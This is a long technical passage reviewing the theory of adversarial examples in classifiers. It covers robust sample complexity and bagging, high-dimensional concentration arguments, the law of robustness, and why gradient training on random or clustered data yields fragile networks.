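Another way to estimate how many examples a learner needs is to measure the complexity of the class of functions it chooses from. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, define the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class as

average over random signs σᵢ of ( max over h in the class of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) )

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well some function in the class can match pure noise on the n training inputs. If the value is low, training and expected performance are close for every function in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence.

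The adversarial version replaces each function's output with its worst value under attack. For a linear classifier, an L∞ attack lowers the score y(w · x) to

y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the L2 length of w is at most W, this sum is at most W√d. The average of n random signs is typically no larger than 1/√n, so the attack raises the complexity by at most

εW√d / √n

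The dimension appears here too, but its effect is modest for images. If the inputs have length B, the complexity without an attack is at most WB/√n. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is roughly 6% of the length of a typical image, so the attack adds about 6% to this bound. Robust learning may still be harder for linear classifiers, because the attack also reduces their margin on each image. If the learner limits ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂, the extra term no longer grows with d.

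Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst output. According to He and Tao, the classical bounds also depend heavily on network size and can exceed the largest possible loss even without an attack.

### When robust training within a class fails

The Gaussian result covers one kind of data, whereas distribution-free guarantees hold for every distribution, given a class of classifiers to choose from. The usual measure of the class is its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a learner can pick any member that makes the fewest training errors, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to v.

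Adversarial training uses the same method, with errors under attack in place of clean errors. Montasser and colleagues show that it can fail even when v is 1, the class contains a perfectly robust classifier and the learner has unlimited data. More generally, they show that every proper learner, one that must output a member of the class, can fail.

An example of their construction uses 3m inputs, all labelled +1, whose sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap. Every classifier in the class is right on all the clean inputs, but near exactly m of them it has a weak spot where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a weak spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below. Suppose that only 2m of the inputs ever occur, and that one classifier has all its weak spots near the other m.

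A learner's m training examples cover at most half of the inputs that occur. The learner can choose a classifier with no weak spots near those examples, but that classifier must then have m weak spots near unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs do occur, and the training examples give no information about which ones, so on average the classifier fails under attack on at least a quarter of the inputs that occur. Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such classes into one to cover training sets of every size.

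In this example, the learner can avoid the difficulty by combining classifiers. At most one classifier outputs −1 at any point, so a majority vote among any three different ones is correct everywhere. A learner that can output a classifier outside the class, such as this vote, is called improper. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension v and every set of allowed perturbations, but their method can need a number of examples exponential in v.

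### Robust learning by voting

Hanneke and Shaeiri (September 2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, remove this exponential cost. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, their learner reaches a robust error of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples proportional to

(v + ln(1/δ)) / α

Otherwise, it comes within α of the lowest robust error in the class, and the denominator contains α² instead of α. Ordinary learning needs the same numbers of examples, up to constant factors. The rates cannot be improved in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker is not allowed to change anything.

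The method is a form of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. For each classifier, it keeps each of the n training examples with probability 1/2 and picks the member of the hypothesis class with the fewest errors under attack on the examples kept. The idealised version uses all 2ⁿ subsets.

To see why voting helps when a perfectly robust classifier exists, leave out one training example at a time and test the vote of the remaining data on it. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote then fails under attack. The proof shows that q is at most 60v:

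1. For each of the q examples, fix one perturbed input on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example must be wrong there.
2. Classifiers trained with the example are always right there, because they withstand every attack on their own training data. Over all subsets, at least a quarter of the classifiers are therefore wrong at each fixed input.
3. It follows that at least one sixteenth of the subsets produce classifiers that are wrong on q/5 or more of the fixed inputs.
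4. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q inputs. One of the patterns with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a large share of the subsets.
5. But a subset can produce that pattern only if it omits every example where the pattern has an error. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do so, which is too few once q exceeds 60v.

The share of failures is therefore at most 60v/n. Combining votes trained on different amounts of the data then turns this bound into the guarantee for new examples.

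Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the same rate slightly earlier for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit this result and say they reached theirs independently. Montasser's method draws its training subsets with replacement. When the class contains no perfectly robust classifier, his rate is worse by logarithmic factors. Both papers are recent preprints, but they prove the shared rate in different ways.

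Montasser's analysis also shows that an attacker must fool at least half of the classifiers with one perturbation to defeat a vote, whereas an attacker facing a single classifier can choose the perturbation that works best against it. A large fraction of the classifiers can therefore each be fooled by some perturbation, even as the largest fraction fooled by any one perturbation falls towards zero.

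Voting adds computation. Montasser proves that a learner that can access the class only by running robust training may need as many runs as the class's dual VC dimension, which can be as high as 2^(v+1) − 1. For v = 10 that is 2,047 runs, and with fewer the learner can fail no matter how many examples it has. The dual VC dimension is much smaller than this maximum for many natural classes, including linear classifiers. Ordinary learning can achieve the best rate with a vote among three classifiers.

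### How the results fit together

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robustness can need more data. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that it does not, but they compare different quantities than Schmidt and colleagues do.

| Result | Data | Allowed output | Examples for clean accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Gaussian classes | Any classifier | 1 | About √d, for a fixed budget |
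| Montasser and colleagues | Worst case | Only members of the class | Roughly proportional to v | No number is enough for some classes |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | Worst case | Any classifier, including votes | Proportional to v | Proportional to v |

Linear classifiers of the kind in the Gaussian model have a VC dimension of d, the number of features. With 10,000 features, the distribution-free theory therefore gives a requirement on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian distribution is much easier than the worst case, needing one example for clean accuracy and on the order of 100 for robust accuracy. Robustness can thus require many more examples on an easy distribution without raising the number required in the worst case.

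The distribution-free guarantee also applies to a vote among classifiers, whereas researchers normally train a single network. This difference might contribute to robust overfitting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether bagging reduces it. A vote helps only if its members fail on different perturbations. Networks seem to share many weaknesses after standard training, since adversarial examples often transfer between them. But the theorem's classifiers, unlike these networks, withstand every attack on their own training data.

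The guarantee also does not rule out a conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because it compares the learner with the most robust classifier in the class, however inaccurate that classifier is. Tsipras and colleagues describe a distribution with one strong feature and many weak ones. On this distribution, the learner would approach 95% robust accuracy but could not exceed 95% clean accuracy without losing robustness.

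For deep networks, the main obstacle is the size of the VC dimension, v. With 50,000 training images, the limit of 60v failures is informative only if v is below about 833. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so their VC dimension is probably at least comparable to the number of images. The equality between ordinary and robust learning therefore concerns worst-case rates, and at the size of current networks neither rate explains the accuracy that researchers observe.

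## High-dimensional geometry and the fitting of noisy labels

If a classifier gets even a tiny share of inputs wrong, almost every input may lie close to one of those errors, because the input space has so many dimensions. Adversarial examples would then follow from imperfect generalisation, and removing them would require removing nearly all test error. Theorists have proved this for some idealised distributions, but the evidence for photographs is much weaker.

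### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a random point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

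The explanation is concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n. When n is large, nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole. Suppose the errors form a cap around a pole and cover 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the cap begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, it begins at 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is about 0.10 away from it.

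By a classical isoperimetric theorem, no other set covering the same share of the surface is farther from random points on average. Gilmer and colleagues therefore obtain a limit for every classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one error in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit.

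A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It squares the coordinates, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside this range, but the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion because the errors in the coefficients cancel out on random points. An attacker can cause a misclassification by shifting a point towards the coordinates with the worst coefficients. When Gilmer and colleagues started from perfect coefficients, training lowered the average loss but introduced misclassifications.

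Robustness is still possible under the theorem, which does not constrain a classifier without errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. It links any two points separated by no more than a threshold slightly above √2. Almost all points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so they form one large group, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and remain isolated. A small perturbation does not change these links.

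The theorem also covers only errors on the spheres, which are the data manifold here. The best boundary lies halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from each. A push straight off the inner sphere therefore crosses even a perfect classifier's boundary after 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 it takes to reach an error along the sphere. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, so the theorem may not apply to the examples that attackers usually find.

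### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same geometry to noisy copies of a single image. Suppose that someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies. If the network is linear, its errors fill one side of a plane, and the nearest error to the clean image is at a distance of exactly

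σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, this distance is 0.23, regardless of the number of dimensions. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an image with 150,528 values. For the larger image, the nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

The formula can fail for a nonlinear classifier. Suppose a classifier errs on all points more than 38.96 from the larger image, and on no others. About 1% of noise vectors are that long, so its error rate in noise is about 1%, yet the clean image is far from any error. However, for any classifier with a 1% error rate in noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. In this example, a typical copy is 38.80 from the clean image and so only 0.16 from an error.

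Ford and colleagues found that trained networks resemble linear ones. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, though individual images can deviate. For example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, from which the linear model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

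If errors in noise and adversarial errors are connected, reducing one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased both the amount of noise the network tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it resisted small attacks but did no better in noise. Several published defences that only hide gradients from the attacker also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so measuring this accuracy is an easy way to check claims of robustness.

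These results connect robustness with accuracy on noisy images rather than clean ones. A network could classify every clean test image correctly and still misclassify noisy ones. Training on noisy images still leaves many of these errors. With σ = 0.15, one CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

The required error rates are also extremely low. For a typical noisy copy with σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from any error, the network can misclassify at most about one copy in 3.5 million. Ford and colleagues note that their findings are compatible with adversarial training lowering accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training also doesn't help with every kind of altered image. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the standard one.

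### Limits for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a more flexible model of images. They assume that a generator turns a latent code of d normally distributed numbers into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, it has a Lipschitz constant L, so a small change to the code changes the image only a little. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for every classifier

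share of images whose predicted class changes within a distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

For η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If images are about as long as their codes and L is 1, this η is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The result also helps explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If two accurate classifiers agree on almost all images, most images have a small perturbation that changes both predictions.

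However, this theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, so the limit it places on robustness does not depend on imperfect generalisation. A smooth generator connects the classes through a continuous range of natural images, and in high dimensions most images lie near the border between classes. Crossing that border can change the true label, in which case the altered image is not an adversarial example. Ford and colleagues mention related theorems by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Dohmatob, which also bound robustness for particular distributions.

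Fawzi and colleagues show that the limits for attacks on and off the data manifold differ by at most a factor of two. Any classifier can be modified to replace its input with the closest image the generator can produce, then classify that image. The replacement is at most twice as far from the original image as the attacked input was. If the original classifier resists all changes on the manifold up to length r, the modified one therefore resists all changes up to r/2. This is consistent with the observation that a network can be far more robust on the manifold than off it, and suggests that the difference is avoidable in principle.

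### Concentration in real images

To compare their limit with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained image generators that take 100 numbers as input on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives distances as a share of the typical image norm. For at least a quarter of the images, a change no larger than the stated distance is enough to change the predicted class.

| Images and network | Error rate | Distance, on the manifold | Distance, any change | Theoretical limit |
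|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, standard training | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.02% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard network fails at about 1/500 of the distance that the theorem allows. Concentration under this model therefore cannot explain most of the network's vulnerability. The adversarially trained network makes four times as many errors but withstands changes ten times as large, so its robustness did not come from better generalisation.

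Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for MNIST by asking how far a set of errors could be from the digits. They placed a plane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. A trained convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. They also placed a plane perpendicular to a direction of low variance. The region beyond it contained just 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to it was 0.084. For these images, the distance to the nearest error depends far more on where the errors are than on how common they are.

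People also misclassify some images, but small perturbations rarely fool them, which is further, though imperfect, evidence. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. A generator with 100 dimensions would not contradict human robustness, because the limit of 10% is already large. The classes might also come from separate generators, with gaps between the classes, which would fit the distances Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a geometric warning that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

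### The law of robustness

Concentration also limits how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ² that the input does not predict. A function that captured the true relation exactly would have a mean squared training error of about σ². To get the error down to σ² − ε, a network has to fit some of the noise. If it has p weights, its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least about

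(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The proof counts functions, and its outline is short when the labels are random and the fit is exact:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen without looking at the data. In high dimensions its output is nearly the same for almost all inputs, so it takes either the value 1 or the value −1 with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
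2. Since both labels are common, the function has to take its rare value on a fixed share of the n training inputs. The probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p weights can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must therefore be at least about nd/L².

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. A network would need about 150 million weights to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1. 50,000 weights could be enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant would then be at least about 55. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem leaves constants unspecified.

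The law is consistent with Salman and colleagues' finding that wider networks lose less accuracy when trained for robustness. But size is only a necessary condition for robustness, and wide networks still have almost none after standard training. The law does not apply to networks that don't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and see support for this in Rice and colleagues' results on early stopping.

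### When the data have few dimensions

The law assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function is nearly constant across the inputs, as on a high-dimensional sphere. Bubeck and Sellke note that some curved low-dimensional manifolds also satisfy this assumption, with the manifold's own dimension replacing d, which sharply reduces the required network size. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class occupy 10 to 20 dimensions. With d = 20, the law requires only about a million weights, fewer than most modern image classifiers have. The manifold's scale also matters, since a sphere of radius 1/2 behaves as if it had four times as many dimensions.

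Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, but called the comparison highly speculative. If the digits have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke predict that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This prediction assumes that the data have thousands of effective dimensions. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to 14 million × 40 = 560 million weights, a size that networks had already reached. Until someone measures the relevant dimension more reliably, we can't use their law to tell whether ImageNet networks were too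 small.

Other theorists have relaxed the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution with bounded inputs, but their lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is only of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), this is about 1.004, which hardly restricts a network. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks without the limit on weight size that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem requires. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers other cases, including networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another.

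### Smooth fits and new data

The law relates training error to smoothness, but robust accuracy concerns new data. Bubeck and Sellke illustrate the difference with a function that stores every training input and its label, outputs that label at the input, and falls smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the bump around each training input falls to zero before reaching any other training input. The function therefore fits every label with a moderate Lipschitz constant, and it uses n(d + 1) stored numbers, almost the minimum that the law allows. But a new random input is also about 1.41 from every stored one, so the function outputs zero there and does not generalise.

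Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between training error, smoothness and robust test error an open problem. *Does Order Matter* addresses it for squared loss. Let ρ be the perturbation budget and L the Lipschitz constant. An attack then changes the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss cannot be much higher than the clean one. The loss on new data, however, is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. Together these facts give

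robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − ( √(clean training loss) + Lρ )²

If the network fits every label and σ² = 0.04, L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Without any attack it would be at least 0.04, so the gap comes from fitting noise and not from the perturbations.

*Does Order Matter* uses the gap to derive lower limits on L. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the limit is again of order n^(1/d). Among functions with low robust loss, it also depends on the budget. But for 50,000 examples with 3,072 input values each, this second limit is informative only if an unspecified constant in the proof is below about 0.5. The paper includes no experiments, and its limits do not involve the number of weights. More importantly, a lower limit on L cannot show that a smooth network will be robust on new data, and showing this is the harder half of the problem.

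### Memorised wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels can damage robustness while leaving clean accuracy almost intact. Suppose natural inputs fall into many small groups, each so compact that an attacker can change any member into any other within the allowed budget. All members of a group have the same true label, but 1% of the training labels are wrong. A classifier memorises each wrong label by misclassifying a tiny region around that example and is right everywhere else.

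A new input almost never falls into one of these regions, so clean error stays near zero. But an attacker can move any input in the group into the region. With k training examples per group, the share of groups that contain at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99^k.

| Training examples per group | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 39.5% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 63.4% |
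| 500 | almost 0% | 99.3% |

More data makes this classifier less robust, because each group then contains more wrong labels to memorise. Ignoring the wrong labels would reduce both errors to zero. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, an actual network lost its robustness as it fitted the 10% of labels that were wrong.

Photographs are less densely packed than these invented groups. If a test image is farther than the perturbation budget from every mislabelled training image, an attack cannot move it into a tiny region around one of them. Memorising the wrong labels can then harm robustness only if it distorts the network's output over larger distances.

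### Fragility without label noise

Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a linear model that reaches low test error before it becomes robust, even though every label is correct. Each input has one informative coordinate, with variance γ, and d irrelevant ones, each with variance 1. The label is the informative coordinate divided by √γ. In the simplest case, the learner sees one example and uses a multiple of it as its weights, so the weights include that example's irrelevant coordinates.

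With γ = 1,000 and d = 50,000, their formulas give a test error of 0.048 for the best multiple, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The irrelevant coordinates of a new input have a length of about 224, but they typically shift the prediction by only 0.21 because they point in a random direction. An attacker who aligns a perturbation with the irrelevant part of the weights needs a length of only 4.7 to shift the prediction by 1. Changing the true label by 1 would require changing the informative coordinate by about 32. Ranade and Sahai find that more training examples reduce this sensitivity, but only after the test error has become small.

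## Mathematical analyses of what gradient training finds

Gradient training may end at a fragile network even when a robust one exists and the training data are sufficient to find it. Theorists have studied this fragility in networks with random weights, where training starts, and in the networks that training approaches if it runs for a very long time. They have proved that, for some clustered data, standard training leads to a network that generalises well but is fragile, although an equally accurate and much more robust network exists.

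### Networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's weights are usually random numbers. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most such networks, a small change to almost any input x reverses the sign of the output. For an input with d values, the change has a length of about

‖x‖ / √d

up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, this is 1.8% of the input's length for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.26% for an image with 150,528 values.

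A single linear unit shows where this scale comes from. Suppose its weight vector w is random, independent of the input x, and has a length of about 1. Then w and x are nearly perpendicular, and the output w · x is typically only about ‖x‖/√d in magnitude. Moving x by about that distance along w is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the output.

The argument for deeper networks relies on the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduce it to three facts that hold with high probability for random weights:

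1. The output at x lies between −a and a.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which reverses the output's sign. If the input values are around 1 in size, a and C do not depend on d, so this distance stays constant while the length of the input grows like √d.

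The third fact is difficult to prove for ReLU networks because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Daniely and Schacham assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Few of the active units then switch off over such a short distance, and those that remain active keep the gradient from shrinking. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) replaced this assumption with a much milder one about layer widths. They showed that a random network is very close to linear in a fairly large ball around the input, which is similar to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples.

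*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses concentration of measure instead of gradients. Rotating the input has the same effect on a random first layer as drawing new weights, so the input behaves like a random point among its own rotated versions. If the network gives each sign to a fixed share of those versions, nearly every version is close to one with the opposite sign. This proof covers ReLU networks of any constant depth, but it does not show how to find the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step finds an adversarial perturbation with at least 95% probability, but only for smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLU.

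The convolutional theorems do not directly cover ordinary colour images. They require the number of values at each position to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, and a colour image has only three values per pixel.

### What random networks explain

An untrained network has learned nothing, so its fragility cannot result from a trade-off with accuracy, from memorised labels or from useful non-robust features. The fragility does not depend on the data either, because Daniely and Schacham's theorem applies to every input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. The limits that Fawzi and colleagues derived, by contrast, depend on a model of the images.

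But an untrained network is correct only by chance, so an adversarial example here is just a perturbed input whose output has changed sign. Training also changes the weights and could remove the fragility. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image to a length of 28. They could fool the networks on most images with changes only a few units long, while the formula for random weights gives a length of 1. These distances are of a similar order, but that does not establish that the fragility came from the initial weights.

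### Two kinds of margin

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training data in many ways. The training method determines which fit the network reaches, a preference theorists call implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, described this bias for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous.

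Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two common losses, the logistic and the exponential. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights keep growing forever, but their direction settles. Rescaled to a suitable size, they approach a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

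Here θ is the vector of all weights, N(x) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1, or equivalently the largest score at a given weight size. Theorists call this the maximum margin in parameter space.

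For a linear classifier, small weights mean a large margin (the distance from the training inputs to the decision boundary), so minimising the weights also maximises robustness on those inputs. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that small weights and robustness can conflict in two-layer networks.

Their simplest example has d training inputs. Input i has the value √d in position i and zero everywhere else, and half the inputs have each label. Take d = 10,000, so that each input has a length of 100 and any two are 141 apart. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per input, give every training example a score of exactly 1:

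- The units of the robust network have negative biases, so each responds only to its own input and stays well below its threshold on all the others. No change shorter than 50 can reverse a label.
- The units of the fragile network point in the same directions but have no biases. On any input, all the other units sit exactly at their thresholds, so a tiny push switches them on.

An attacker can push a positive input slightly towards all 5,000 negative inputs at once. Each of the 5,000 units then contributes only −0.0004, but together they lower the score from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2.83.

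Maximising the margin favours the fragile network because ‖θ‖², the measure of weight size, includes the biases. Rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights can reduce ‖θ‖² without changing the outputs. The smallest value this can reach is about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one.

### Fragility on the training data

Vardi and colleagues then prove that every stationary point is fragile if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. They take m inputs of length √d and require m to be at most about a third of d/p, where p is the largest inner product between two different inputs. If both labels are common, one perturbation reverses the prediction on every training example, and its length is at most of order

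√(d/m)

With about d nearly perpendicular examples, this length stays constant as d grows. With about √d random examples, it is of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, some two-layer network withstands changes of length proportional to √d.

The perturbation is a small multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. At a stationary point, each hidden unit's weight vector is also a combination of training inputs, which is what makes this direction so effective. For a positive example, the proof has three steps:

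1. The example has a score of exactly 1.
2. Subtracting the perturbation does not increase the input to any unit that votes for the positive class.
3. It does increase the inputs to the units that vote for the negative class, by enough to lower the score by at least 2.

The score therefore ends at −1 or below. The perturbation depends on the training data but not on the network, so it transfers to every network that training might approach, whatever its width or initial weights.

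Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the limit on m is stricter than necessary. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, and one short perturbation reversed the predictions on all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks had no pattern to generalise. The theorem also concerns only training examples. Neither the experiments nor the theorem shows that the preference that makes a network generalise can also make it fragile.

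### Good generalisation and fragility from one preference

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, filled this gap by studying new inputs from clustered data. The k cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, so any two centres are about √(2d) apart. Inputs vary around their centre with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. All inputs in a cluster share a label, and no labels are wrong. Frei and colleagues prove three results.

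The first concerns generalisation. If the number of training examples is at least k(ln d)², every stationary point of the margin problem classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many weights the network has. This number is close to the minimum, because a learner needs at least one example from each cluster. The proof also requires an upper limit on the number of examples, but the limit grows faster than any power of d.

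They also construct a robust network with one hidden unit per cluster. As in the example above, a negative bias keeps each unit inactive on the other clusters. For large d, this network classifies almost every new input correctly and withstands all changes shorter than √d/8.

The networks that training converges towards are not robust. If each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length at most order √(d/k) reverses their predictions on almost all new inputs. Relative to the distance between clusters, this bound shrinks like 1/√k.

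The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. An input at a cluster centre has a score of 1 or −1, because the other centres are nearly perpendicular to it. But the weight vector has length √(k/d), since it contains a component for every cluster, so a change of length √(d/k) brings the score to zero. Near any given input, the robust network responds to only one cluster, so an attacker cannot use the others. Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are also sensitive to all k directions.

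For example, suppose d is 1,000,000 and there are 1,600 very tight clusters whose centres are perpendicular and 1,414 apart. A change of length 25 is enough to move an input to the linear classifier's boundary, while the bound for the robust network is 125. For trained networks, the theorem gives the same dependence on d and k as for the linear classifier, but with an unspecified constant.

A single network can be both accurate and robust on this task, so the two properties do not conflict. The training set is also large enough, since a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be both accurate and robust if the clusters were tight. The fragility comes from gradient training's bias towards small weights, which also prevents harmful overfitting. Widening the network does not help, so reaching the size that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for a smooth fit does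 not ensure that training finds one.

### A changed activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply that the preference can favour robustness if the hidden units respond differently. They use the same kind of clustered data, scaled so that the centres have length 1, and replace each unit's ReLU output with

max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

When p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. This reduces the output of units that point only roughly towards an input. If a class has 25 clusters with perpendicular centres, a unit pointing in their average direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each centre. With p = 3, its response to a centre is only 4% of what a ReLU would give, while a unit pointing straight at that centre responds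 exactly as a ReLU would.

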